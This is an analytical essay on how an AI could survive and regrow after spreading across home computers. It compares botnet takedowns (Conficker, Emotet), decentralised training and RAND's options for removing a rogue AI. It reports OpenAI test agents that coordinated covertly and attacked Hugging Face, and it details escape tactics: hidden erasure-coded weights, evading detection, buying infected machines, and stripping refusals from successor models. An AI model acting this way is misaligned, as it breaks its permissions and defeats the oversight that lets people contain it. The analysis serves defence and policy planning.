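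In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to understand how the test was scored, rather than to survive or escape.

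The agents had not dispersed. They were part of OpenAI's own evaluation and ran on computing power that OpenAI controlled, so the company could have stopped all of them at any time, but it first had to find out that they were responsible. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

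A dispersed AI probably could not have done the same thing with a model of that class. The chain of 313 home computers running a 10-terabyte model could also keep about 1,200 tasks going at once, but each task would get only about 16,000 tokens in three days. Qwen 3.8 27B uses about seven times that many on one of Artificial Analysis's tasks. The comparison is only approximate because the 10-terabyte size is an assumption. Thousands of small models on gaming cards would have been fast enough, but it is much less clear whether they would have been skilled enough.

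The incident supports Ngo's ranking of the dangers, at least for 2026. It doesn't show that escaped agents are harmless, and an AI inside a data centre could also prepare to spread. One participant in the 2026 discussion imagined an AI that seized a data centre, used the chips to train a small model in its own hacking skills, and left copies of the small model in as many places as it could before anyone cut the power. Another replied that companies keep copies of frontier models offline and could use them for defence after resetting the machines. The outcome would then depend on how quickly defenders with better models could remove many weak copies.

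## Conficker and Emotet: malware that survived and malware that regrew

Defenders have spent decades clearing malware off home computers, though nobody has yet had to clear copies of an AI off them. Conficker and Emotet were both botnets, networks of infected computers that someone controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Conficker, a worm from 2008, stayed on many machines for years but did little with them. Police dismantled Emotet, a criminal network, in January 2021, but it was active again by that November.

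### How defenders cut Conficker off

Conficker exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed in October 2008, a month before the worm appeared. About a third of Windows machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. The worm searched the internet for such machines, and a second version also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords on shared folders. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that on 20 November 2008 one research institute's monitoring system was recording about 3,000 infected computers an hour trying to break in. Fifteen hours after the numbers began to rise, it was recording 115,000 an hour.

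To receive orders, each infected machine used a built-in formula to generate a list of 250 internet domains every day and tried to contact them. The worm's author could reach the machines by registering any one of these domains, so defenders had to block all 250 every day. A coalition of companies and researchers called the Conficker Working Group worked out the formula, registered the domains first and pointed them at its own servers. This technique, called sinkholing, let the group count the infected machines and kept the author from instructing them.

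In early 2009 the author released a version that generated 50,000 domains a day, spread over more than 100 countries' registries, and that let infected machines update one another directly. The group had less than three weeks to get those registries to cooperate, and mostly succeeded. Two mistakes in March let the author upgrade some machines anyway. In April the upgraded machines downloaded a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and nearly a million people bought it.

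### Six years of infected machines

| Date | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2008 | 1 to 1.5 million | computers with the first version |
| November 2009 | 5 to 13 million | computers with the first two versions |
| About 2015 | nearly 1 million | computers still infected |
| 2017 | over 2.5 million | infections that the security firm Trend Micro detected over the year |

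The 2009 range is wide partly because defenders see internet addresses rather than computers, and one computer may appear under many addresses. The 2017 figure, from CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*, adds up a whole year of detections, so it doesn't mean the worm recovered.

The 2015 estimate comes from *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten), which analysed the Working Group's logs for 62 countries. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, then fell by a median of 37% a year. At that rate, a million infected machines would take about 30 years to fall to one. Several countries had set up national centres that helped internet providers warn customers with infected computers, but these countries cleaned up no faster than the others. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows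 it ran on, which suggests that people with infected computers were less likely than average to replace them.

It is less clear why such a large botnet did so little. The Working Group's blocking is the best explanation, but Conficker's author does not seem to have tried hard after April 2009. The Rendon Group suggests that the publicity may have scared the author off, or that the author was waiting for a buyer. By 2015 the attackers had long abandoned the botnet.

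Conficker also kept spreading after defenders had cut most of it off from its author. The number of infected machines rose for well over a year, because the malware could copy itself without orders. But it could not find new ways into machines without its author. Once it had infected most of the machines its existing methods could reach, the number of infected machines could only fall.

Another botnet, Srizbi, shows how much this depended on keeping the author out. In late 2008 the security company FireEye registered the domains that Srizbi's machines contacted, just as the Working Group later did. FireEye couldn't afford to continue for more than about two weeks, and the operators regained control of the machines.

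### Emotet's removal and return

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators infected computers by emailing malicious Word documents, and later sold access to those computers to gangs that installed ransomware and other malware. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, investigators found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and 17 January 2021.

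Police in several countries took over Emotet's network from the inside that month. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes several hundred servers around the world, some used to make the network harder to take down. Police replaced the malware on the servers with their own file, which infected computers downloaded as a routine update. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators. On 25 April 2021 the police used the same route to uninstall Emotet. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) describes this as effectively wiping out the entire botnet, which Conficker's defenders never came close to doing.

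Emotet returned less than seven months later. On the evening of 14 November, a researcher writing on the security blog cyber.wtf (2021) saw machines infected with TrickBot, another criminal botnet, downloading a new version of Emotet that seemed to have just been built. Emotet had previously installed TrickBot on its victims' computers, so the two botnets had swapped roles. Cryptolaemus, a group of researchers who had helped the police, told The Record that they had known Emotet could return this way.

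The infected machines were gone, but some of the group, a supply of other infected machines, and demand for Emotet had survived. Police had arrested two people, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021), but enough of the group remained at large to write new software and set up new servers. TrickBot, which had itself come back from a supposed takedown, still had infected machines. As for demand, Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who thought the people behind the Conti ransomware had strongly influenced Emotet's return.

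The file that police used to remove Emotet did not remove the other malware Emotet had installed, so some of the TrickBot machines that helped Emotet return may have been ones it had infected before.

Emotet regrew only partially. Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022) counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries in the four months after Emotet returned. That is 8% of the earlier 1.6 million, though the earlier count covered more than twice as long. Emotet sent waves of spam in 2022, mostly to Japan and Italy, then paused for months. It resumed on 7 March 2023 and switched from Word documents to OneNote files nine days later, according to Cisco Talos' *Emotet switches to OneNote* (2023). By early April it was quiet again. In July the security company ESET's research blog, WeLiveSecurity (2023), reported that it was still inactive,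 most probably because its operators had not found an effective new way to infect people.

Emotet recovered after losing its machines, while Conficker did not recover despite keeping its machines, because only Emotet still had somebody who could make new plans and had a way to reach computers. Even that was not enough for Emotet in 2023, when its operators apparently ran out of methods that worked.

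Sality was harder for defenders to disrupt, and it still shrank. It had been active since at least 2003, and it had no central server to seize because its machines passed instructions directly to one another. At its peak it gave its suspected Russian operators access to as many as a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Authorities disrupted it on 31 August 2026 by exploiting the way its machines communicated. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, reports that they cut off more than 15,000 computers. After at least 23 years, Sality apparently had only a small fraction of its former machines left.

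### The largest botnets now

Botnets have since become as large as Conficker was. TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks* (2026) reports that the largest botnet tracked by the security company Qrator Labs grew from 1.33 million devices to 13.5 million in about a year. Its operators use it to flood websites with traffic, which requires very little from each device.

Running a model needs much more computing power than running malware. If all 13.5 million devices were television boxes like those Zhou and Freeman tested, at 15 boxes per copy, they could run 900,000 copies of a 26-billion-parameter model. Each copy would produce only 0.39 tokens per second, for a total of about 350,000 tokens per second, or roughly the output of 10,000 RTX 4090 cards at 35 tokens per second each. The real figure would be lower because many botnet devices are routers and cameras that could not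 run even a small part of such a model.

Recent botnets are more relevant to how an AI might reach homes, because Kimwolf got past home routers on a large scale. According to The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets Behind Record 31.4 Tbps Global DDoS* (2026), it entered through residential proxy networks, which route other people's internet traffic through household devices. From there it could attack devices behind the router. In March 2026, the US Justice Department disrupted Kimwolf and three related botnets, which together had infected at least 3 million devices.

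Some malware operators have also replaced the kind of domains that defenders blocked to contain Conficker. A program called Aeternum reads its commands from a public blockchain, a shared record copied across many computers, so defenders have no domain or server to seize.

### An AI that makes its own decisions

Sinkholing works because malware waits for commands. A capable AI copy could decide for itself what to do, so cutting it off from the others would disrupt their coordination without stopping any of them. It might also avoid the limit that Conficker reached at the end of 2010. Guan and colleagues' worm, for example, learned to exploit new flaws without an author to update it.

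Nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker after six years, but none of them could do anything new. The precedent would be much more worrying if each machine had been able to make its own decisions, because any one of them might then have started rebuilding the botnet.

However, people made the decisions behind Emotet, so police could erase the malware from every computer without affecting those people. An AI would make its decisions on the same machines that defenders were cleaning, so an operation as thorough as the one in April 2021 would remove the decision-maker too. That operation was possible because every infected computer accepted updates from servers that police had captured. AI copies that worked separately would have no such common channel. Copies that shared plans or improvements would need one, and defenders can get into a network that has no central server,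 as they did with Sality, although it took them a very long time.

An AI would also need a way to regain resources. Criminals sell access to infected machines, as Emotet's operators did for years and Kimwolf's did too, so an AI with some money could buy access to new computers without finding any security flaws itself. Getting the kind of help that Emotet got would be harder. Other criminals wanted Emotet back because it had been useful to them, but they would have less reason to help a model small enough to run on home computers, since they could download it themselves.

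### An AI that is harder to hide

Conficker stayed hidden partly by limiting its use of the computer and the network. A 27-billion-parameter model can't do the same while running, because it takes up so much of the graphics card. Somebody trying to play a game on that computer would probably notice.

The file of weights could also reveal the AI. Emotet repeatedly changed its own code so that antivirus programs, which look for known code, would miss it. An AI could make small changes to its weights for the same purpose, but it could hardly hide a new 15-gigabyte file on the disk. But many people download open models deliberately, so finding one doesn't show that a machine has been captured.

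Conficker also survived best where people maintained their computers poorly. Asghari and colleagues found that, among countries at the same level of technological development, those with high software piracy rates had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user at the peak as those with low rates. People with pirated copies of Windows often turned off updates. Such neglected computers rarely have a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

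Conficker's rate of decline therefore probably overstates how long AI copies would last. If 22,500 copies, the middle estimate for home computers, stopped spreading and their number fell by 37% a year, about 1,400 would be left after six years, and the last would disappear after more than 20. If owners and defenders removed 90% a year, the last would disappear after a little over four years. No study has measured the true rate for AI copies, and copies that continued to spread would last longer at either rate.

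An AI could avoid much of this attention by running only when the owner was away, or by leaving most of its copies as idle files until a simple trigger, such as a timer, started them.

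## Regrowing from stored weights: what training over the internet has achieved

An AI can survive as stored files with few resources. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest model that copied itself in Palisade's experiment, take up about 119 gigabytes, which fits on a small external drive. A stored file doesn't heat a graphics card or send suspicious traffic, and it stays intact as long as the disk works. Regrowth is harder, because the weights have to run again and the AI then has to make up for whatever has changed in the meantime.

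### Keeping the file

Suppose that an AI leaves six copies on six machines, and that each year one machine in ten breaks or loses its data. A copy then has a 35% chance of lasting ten years (0.9^10), so

chance of losing all six copies = (1 − 0.35)^6 ≈ 8%.

Twenty copies would lower this to about 1 in 5,300.

Coded fragments use the disk space better than full copies. An erasure code, which storage companies use to rebuild data after a disk fails, could cut the file into ten 12-gigabyte pieces and compute 60 fragments from them, any ten of which could rebuild the file. The fragments take up as much space as six full copies. With each one on its own machine, the chance that fewer than ten would survive for ten years is about 1 in 1,900.

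Fragments are less likely than full copies to survive a thorough search. If defenders wiped 95% of the machines, there would be a 26% chance that at least one of six full copies survived, but less than a 0.1% chance that at least ten of the 60 fragments did. The AI would also need a list of where the fragments are, which defenders could find. All these figures assume that the machines fail independently, and an AI that kept every copy with one cloud company could lose them all in an afternoon.

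An AI would not need to hide copies of open-weight models, because so many people already have them that no government could recall them all. Hidden storage matters only for unpublished weights, such as those of a stolen frontier model or a model that the AI has retrained for itself.

### Why a file falls behind

Someone or something has to load a stored file before the model can run. A timer can start a program on an old laptop, but the laptop can't run a 119-gigabyte model, which took two data-centre cards in Palisade's experiment. Emotet came back because people still at large rebuilt it, and an AI that exists only as a file has nobody to do that unless it arranged for help beforehand.

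The model also stops improving while it is in storage. If free, open models that run on one gaming card stay five months to a year behind the frontier, within about a year they would be at least as capable as a frontier model hidden today. The hidden model would probably still know more facts, but many of the security flaws it had learned about would have been fixed, and it would have to read about newer ones.

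A survivor could regain ground in three ways:

- run the old weights on better hardware
- switch to a newer open-weight model
- train itself further

### Better hardware

An AI that runs its old weights on better hardware can regain speed and run more copies, but it gains no skill. This helps it only if the threshold for danger is fixed and the model had already reached it.

Gaming cards won't provide that hardware soon. If their memory keeps growing at its pace since 2020, a single card will hold the 119-gigabyte file in about 23 years and a 10-terabyte model in about a century. But a DGX Spark, a small AI computer that hobbyists already link together, has 128 gigabytes, just enough for the 119-gigabyte file. Data centres also sell their old cards, so an AI with money and a human helper could probably run the 122-billion-parameter model in one room today.

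### A newer open-weight model

Downloading a newer model gives the largest gain for the least work. Whether the AI has then survived depends on what counts as the AI. If the AI is its weights, the newer model has replaced it, as happens to the first agents in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*.

If the AI is its aims and plans, it might carry on. Palisade's agents copied the weights, the harness and the prompt to each new machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that every copy in the chain from Canada to India passed the original prompt on to the next. The goal was a short piece of text that a different model could have read just as well.

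A different model might not cooperate, however. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused the task in 77 of its 124 runs, and Qwen3.6-27B refused in 11 of 59. The old AI could try to train the refusals out of its successor, or look for a model that someone else had already altered in this way.

The argument that survival leads to regrowth is weaker if a survivor becomes dangerous only by switching to a newer public model, because anyone with bad intentions could start the same model with a similar prompt and get much the same result. The survivor adds only what it has kept besides the weights, such as stolen passwords, money, and access to machines that defenders haven't found. Those could be worth a lot to an AI that had been active recently, but they lose value quickly in storage.

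### How distant machines train together

Further training is the only way for an AI to improve without depending on other people's releases. The usual method is badly suited to the internet because the machines must exchange data at every step. Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each one, every machine reads a different batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list of how much each weight should change. The machines then average their gradients before starting the next step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that on home connections that upload 60 megabits per second, one such exchange for a 671-billion-parameter model would take eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

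Researchers have cut this traffic in two ways. The first is to synchronize rarely. In DiLoCo, each machine trains alone for many steps, then sends only the total change in its weights. In tests, machines could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of machines. Epoch AI reports that going from one machine to eight hurts quality as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5, and that a naive extrapolation to 10,000 machines gives a factor of six.

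The other way is to compress what the machines send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the most aggressive version that anyone has used on a large run. In every block of 4,096 numbers, a machine sends only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position:

compression = (4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146.

Each machine saves the changes it didn't send and adds them to its next update. Covenant's participants also synchronized only once every 30 steps, bringing the total reduction in traffic to about 4,400-fold.

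### The runs so far

Prime Intellect, the company behind *Planetary-Scale Inference*, completed the first large run of this kind in November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model that 30 companies and individuals trained in 42 days on servers across three continents. Each server trained alone for about 38 minutes, then spent several minutes synchronizing with the others. New servers could join by copying the current model from another participant, which took 30 to 60 minutes. When four of the twelve servers dropped out at once, training became unstable and the team had to restart from a saved copy.

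Covenant AI's 72-billion-parameter model, which the company reported in March 2026, took about eight times as much computation. At least 70 participants contributed, with no more than 20 in any one round and an average of 16.9. Each was expected to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre cards. An average round therefore used roughly 135 cards, equivalent to a small data centre but spread over many locations.

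The main exception is Pluralis-8B, from July 2026. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026, *Agora*) trained it in 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards.

| Run | Parameters | Text (tokens) | Calculations | Contributors | Hardware each supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 30, with up to 14 servers at once | servers with 8 H100s |
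| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | at least 70, up to 20 at once | at least 8 B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, joining and leaving | mostly one consumer card |

The counts of training operations in the table are based on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Even the largest is about a twentieth of the European Union's threshold.

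Lidin and colleagues call their training run the largest collaborative run of its kind. 0G Labs (2026) disputes this, claiming that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025. In its press release, the company cites a published research paper as evidence, says it has begun training the model again in public, and promises to release the weights.

Covenant-72B is a respectable model by the standards of 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored a few points lower than LLaMA-2-70B on tests of common sense. A home user in 2026 can download far better models that run on one graphics card.

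The servers' connections also mattered. By the compression formula, each participant's update comes to about 2 gigabytes, so each had to download about 37 gigabytes from the other 19 in a full round. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average under a limit of 500 megabits per second, but at that speed the download alone would take ten minutes. The figures fit if the limit applied to each of a server's eight cards, giving the server 4 gigabits per second. On a 100-megabit home line, the same download would take about 50 minutes. That would be tolerable with longer rounds, but memory is a worse problem for home computers. Every Covenant participant had to hold the whole model, which takes 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and training stores several more numbers for each weight.

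### Training on gaming cards

Pluralis solved the memory problem by splitting the model into seven stages. Each contributor's card held one stage, and many cards held copies of the same stage. A coordinating program called a trainer, which needs no graphics card, sent a piece of text through one machine per stage, then sent the corrections back through the same machines in reverse order. Compression shrank the data passed between stages about a hundredfold. Every 20 steps, machines with the same stage averaged a small part of their weights in the background.

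This resembles Petals, but delay harms training much less than it harms text generation, because the training text already exists and many pieces of it can move through the machines at once.

As expected, the contributors were unreliable. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures. A newcomer usually started with out-of-date weights, so it spent 400 steps only receiving updates and another 100 warming up before its own work counted. The run still reached 63% of the efficiency of H100 cards in one place, and the model was almost as good as one the team trained centrally for comparison.

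The training run depended on Pluralis more than the number of contributors suggests. Only Pluralis's own machines, which had fast and stable connections, did the averaging, because a home computer that dropped out partway through would have spoiled the result for everyone. Pluralis also admitted new machines, assigned them to stages and stored the saved copies from which contributors started. In smaller tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training got worse when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and recovered once the failing machines were removed.

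### Improving a model that already exists

A surviving AI would start with a trained model, so the most relevant run may be INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) started with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempted many mathematics and programming problems, software checked the answers, and training made successful attempts more likely.

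Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, which machines can do without waiting for one another. It took about 4.5 times as much computation as the training itself, so contributors could do most of the work, some of them on consumer cards. A trusted central cluster updated the weights and sent all 62 gigabytes back to the contributors. Each transfer took about 14 minutes on average.

The team reports that the trained model improved on QwQ-32B, but training was fragile. Before the main run, test models repeatedly collapsed after early progress. QwQ was harder to train stably than a similar model, and the team suspects this was because QwQ had already been through reinforcement learning. If so, each round of training might be harder than the last for an AI that kept improving itself this way.

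Prime Intellect exists to promote dispersed training, but it trained INTELLECT-3, a larger successor to its earlier models, on a central cluster. It evidently found this more convenient for making a better model.

### How far behind the frontier

At the end of 2025 Epoch AI put the largest internet-trained models at about a thousandth of the computation that went into frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But it found that internet runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20 times a year, while the frontier was growing five times a year. The time to catch up is then

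years = log(size of the gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5).

A gap of exactly 1,000 times would close in five years, and Epoch estimates five and a half, or about the middle of 2031. It doubts that the growth will last that long without trouble. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, could have done a training run of about 2 × 10^25 calculations in 100 days, which is the scale of GPT-4. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin could match the scale of frontier training runs in 2025. Based on these comparisons, Epoch expects that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. It thinks bandwidth is unlikely to stop them, and that the hard part is persuading enough people to contribute.

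More recent runs suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B came 16 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much computation. That is growth of a little under five times a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are too few to overturn a five-year trend, but they give no sign that training over the internet is catching up.

Companies also train models across several data centres at once. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates this from community training over the internet, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through an example with a dozen huge sites. Authorities could easily find sites like those, but would have much more trouble finding a community run. Epoch concludes that, because of community projects, rules that rely on watching data centres can control only models above a certain size.

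### Training without volunteers

Epoch's estimate is about willing participants, who install the software, leave their machines on and sometimes earn cryptocurrency for it. A hidden AI would have to take over machines or pay for them.

The middle estimate was that the AI could capture 22,500 gaming cards. If all of them were RTX 4090s and trained as efficiently as the Pluralis network, which got about a fifth of its cards' theoretical speed, they could match the computation behind Covenant-72B in two weeks. A run a thousand times larger, about the size of frontier runs in late 2025, would take them 37 years. Both figures are optimistic, since nobody has trained on anywhere near that many home computers, and the losses Epoch describes could make training take several times longer. The cards could do nothing else during training, and their owners would have weeks to notice.

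A hidden AI would have little reason to attempt even the two-week run while companies keep publishing better models for free. Adapting one of those models takes much less training. Covenant AI turned its raw model into a chatbot with a further 14.8 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the amount used in its original training. At the Pluralis network's efficiency, the same amount of training on a 27-billion-parameter model would take a month on about 50 RTX 4090s. So a hidden AI could plausibly adapt a downloaded model to its own aims, but it couldn't plausibly train a frontier model.

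If governments or companies stopped the release of open weights, the AI would have to rely on its own training, which would be easier to disrupt than a group of separate copies. Every run described here depended on something central: Pluralis's averaging machines, Prime Intellect's trusted cluster, or the Cloudflare storage and public blockchain that Covenant's participants used to exchange updates. Defenders could seize such a hub, or join the network and send it bad updates. Anyone could join Covenant AI's run, so a validator tested whether updates improved the model and picked which ones to use. An AI using captured computers would need a similar check, run on machines it was sure nobody else controlled.

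The AI might also find volunteers by hiding its identity. People joined Covenant-72B without needing anyone's approval, for rewards paid through a blockchain. An AI with some money could start a similar project under a human name, and contributors would have no obvious way to tell. But the project would be public, and investigators could ask who was behind it.

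## RAND's 2025 study of how to remove a dispersed AI

A government that discovered a dispersed AI would have to choose between suppressing it, which means keeping the copies few and weak, and eradicating it, which means removing every copy. In November 2025, RAND, an American think tank, published a study of measures that might do either, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). The study assumes that an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that it threatens an imminent catastrophe for people in general and for the US government.

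Vermeer considered only technical measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice. This left three: setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing AI tools to fight the rogue AI. He left out cutting power to particular data centres because it is local, and dropped missile strikes on infrastructure after a first look because they would be hard to extend worldwide.

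He considers an AI much stronger than anything that fits on a gaming card. It has infiltrated key systems, can act in the physical world and needs no human maintainers. Some of his doubts about the three measures depend on that strength, so they matter less for a weak AI. The obstacles from the size of the planet and the design of the internet would be the same for a strong or weak AI.

### Nuclear pulses

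A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces voltages in the wires below. In 1962, an American test called Starfish Prime knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, hundreds of miles away, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026). Vermeer considers using the fastest part of such a pulse to destroy the AI's hardware. That part peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a centimetre of wire, enough to ruin small components.

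The pulse reaches its peak strength on the ground only if the weapon explodes less than about 100 kilometres up, and even then only some 100,000 square kilometres receive more than three quarters of the peak. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between explosions, and nobody knows how long. Buildings weaken the pulse too, and a windowless one with metal siding cuts the field tenfold.

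Nuclear electromagnetic pulses could wreck power grids that people would need to fight what remained of the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulses may not be a viable option, partly because nobody can find out how much damage they would do without setting one off.

The pulse might destroy a larger share of the hardware if the AI ran on home computers, since Vermeer expects big computing facilities to be better shielded than most buildings, and a gaming PC usually has long cables attached. But reaching perhaps 22,500 machines this way would also damage everybody else's electronics. An unplugged external drive holding a copy of the weights might well survive, because it has no long wires and no power.

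### Shutting down the internet

A shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer examines three ways of doing it.

The first uses the border gateway protocol, the system through which the internet's roughly 200,000 networks announce which addresses they can reach. If all the large backbone providers withdrew their announcements at once, nearly all of the internet would become unreachable. To force this, the US government would have to control almost all of these companies at the same time, and most of them are probably based abroad.

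Shutting down the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, looks easier. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use numerical addresses directly. Vermeer presents this as something a clever AI might do, but ordinary malware can do it.

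The third way is to disconnect the cables. There are over 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Some traffic would continue, because large companies have private connections and satellites would still work.

Any of these would cause severe economic harm and disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services. Vermeer thinks that the first two might be feasible for a while but that a full physical shutdown is not. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove the copies without using the internet.

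The effect of a partial shutdown depends on how the AI has dispersed. A model split across machines stops if they lose contact, but reduced bandwidth slows it only slightly. Reduced bandwidth slows copying much more. If congestion cut a home connection's upload speed to a tenth, sending a 15-gigabyte model would take about 17 hours instead of 1 hour 40 minutes. Small models that each run whole on one machine would keep running even without a connection, although they could not receive instructions or steal anything over the network.

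### AI tools

Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. One design, suggested by his colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin", programs that spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. The other is a hunter/killer AI that would track the rogue AI down and delete it.

Digital vermin and a hunter/killer AI would both have to break into computers and keep running there. The vermin would also need to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. A hunter/killer AI would need to be skilled and independent enough to beat its opponent yet remain under human control, and Vermeer suspects that no system could meet both requirements. Its large advantage would be that its owners could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find hardware wherever it could. He considers AI tools more likely to work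 than the other two measures, but highly speculative. Their collateral damage could range from clogged computers to a second AI out of control. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox that he was even more sceptical than Vermeer about this use of AI.

The prospects for removing an AI confined to home computers are much better than Vermeer's general verdict suggests. Models that fit on a gaming card trail the frontier by months, so a hunter could be more capable than its target without being given much independence. Vermin would need almost no intelligence. A 27-billion-parameter model needs most of the memory on a 24-gigabyte card, so a program that filled that memory would keep the model from loading. The owner couldn't use the card for games while the program was running, but could delete it afterwards.

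The legal problem would be harder. The tools would have to enter private computers in dozens of countries without the owners' permission. Police did something similar when they uninstalled Emotet, but they used update servers they had already seized.

Vermeer suggests combining the measures, with tools first, an internet shutdown next and nuclear pulses as a last resort. The order matters because a shutdown would also cut off the tools and stop the security updates that protect uninfected machines. He does not compare the three forms of dispersed AI, but we can infer the likely effects on each from his analysis.

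| Measure | One model split across many machines | Complete small models | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pulses | stops if enough machines fail | an unknown share destroyed | unplugged drives may survive |
| Internet shutdown | stops if the machines lose contact | keep running but cannot spread | unaffected |
| AI tools | stops if they remove every copy of one piece | removed wherever the tools get in | out of reach on unplugged drives |

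Stored weights come through all three.

### Officials who could not identify the attacker

All three measures require the government to know it is fighting an AI. RAND tested how officials might behave before they knew this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the others were RAND analysts.

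In the first half of the story, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks have hit other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, when the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's computers.

The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They found some steps that made sense whoever had attacked, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

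After learning the truth, participants in every run wanted to strike back at the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. Their doubts are weak evidence about what is feasible, because the scenario's writers decided how far the agents had spread. The exercise is better evidence about what officials would lack, such as a way to trace an AI's origin quickly and a private channel to Beijing.

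An attack would be harder to trace if the AI were dispersed over home computers, because it would come from ordinary households in many countries, as attacks by criminal botnets already do. If investigators found a popular open-weight model on one of the machines, they could not tell from the file who had started it. Even OpenAI needed a week after the Hugging Face attack to trace it to agents on its own computers.

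A weak AI could therefore do its worst damage by carrying out an attack that one nuclear power blamed on another, even if it lacked the power to defeat a country itself. No one has shown that small models could cause an attack like the one in the exercise, but this route to disaster requires far less capability than the ones Karnofsky and Vermeer describe.

### Response and resilience

Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026) includes measures like these in a broader plan. The paper relies on Vermeer's analysis, which Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed, so the two sources are not independent.

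He separates response, which deals with an AI that has already escaped control, from resilience, which is preparation to limit the damage that such an AI, or stopping it, could cause. Response has two stages. Containment stops the AI from acting by taking away things it depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Neutralization then removes the threat, and it has to happen before the authorities lift the containment, or the AI can start again.

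Gruetzemacher grades containment by its cost. The mildest measures affect at most one data centre. The next level includes shutting down cloud regions or disrupting networks, and the most severe includes cutting off power across whole countries. His rule for choosing between them is that

damage expected from the AI ≥ damage expected from the containment measure.

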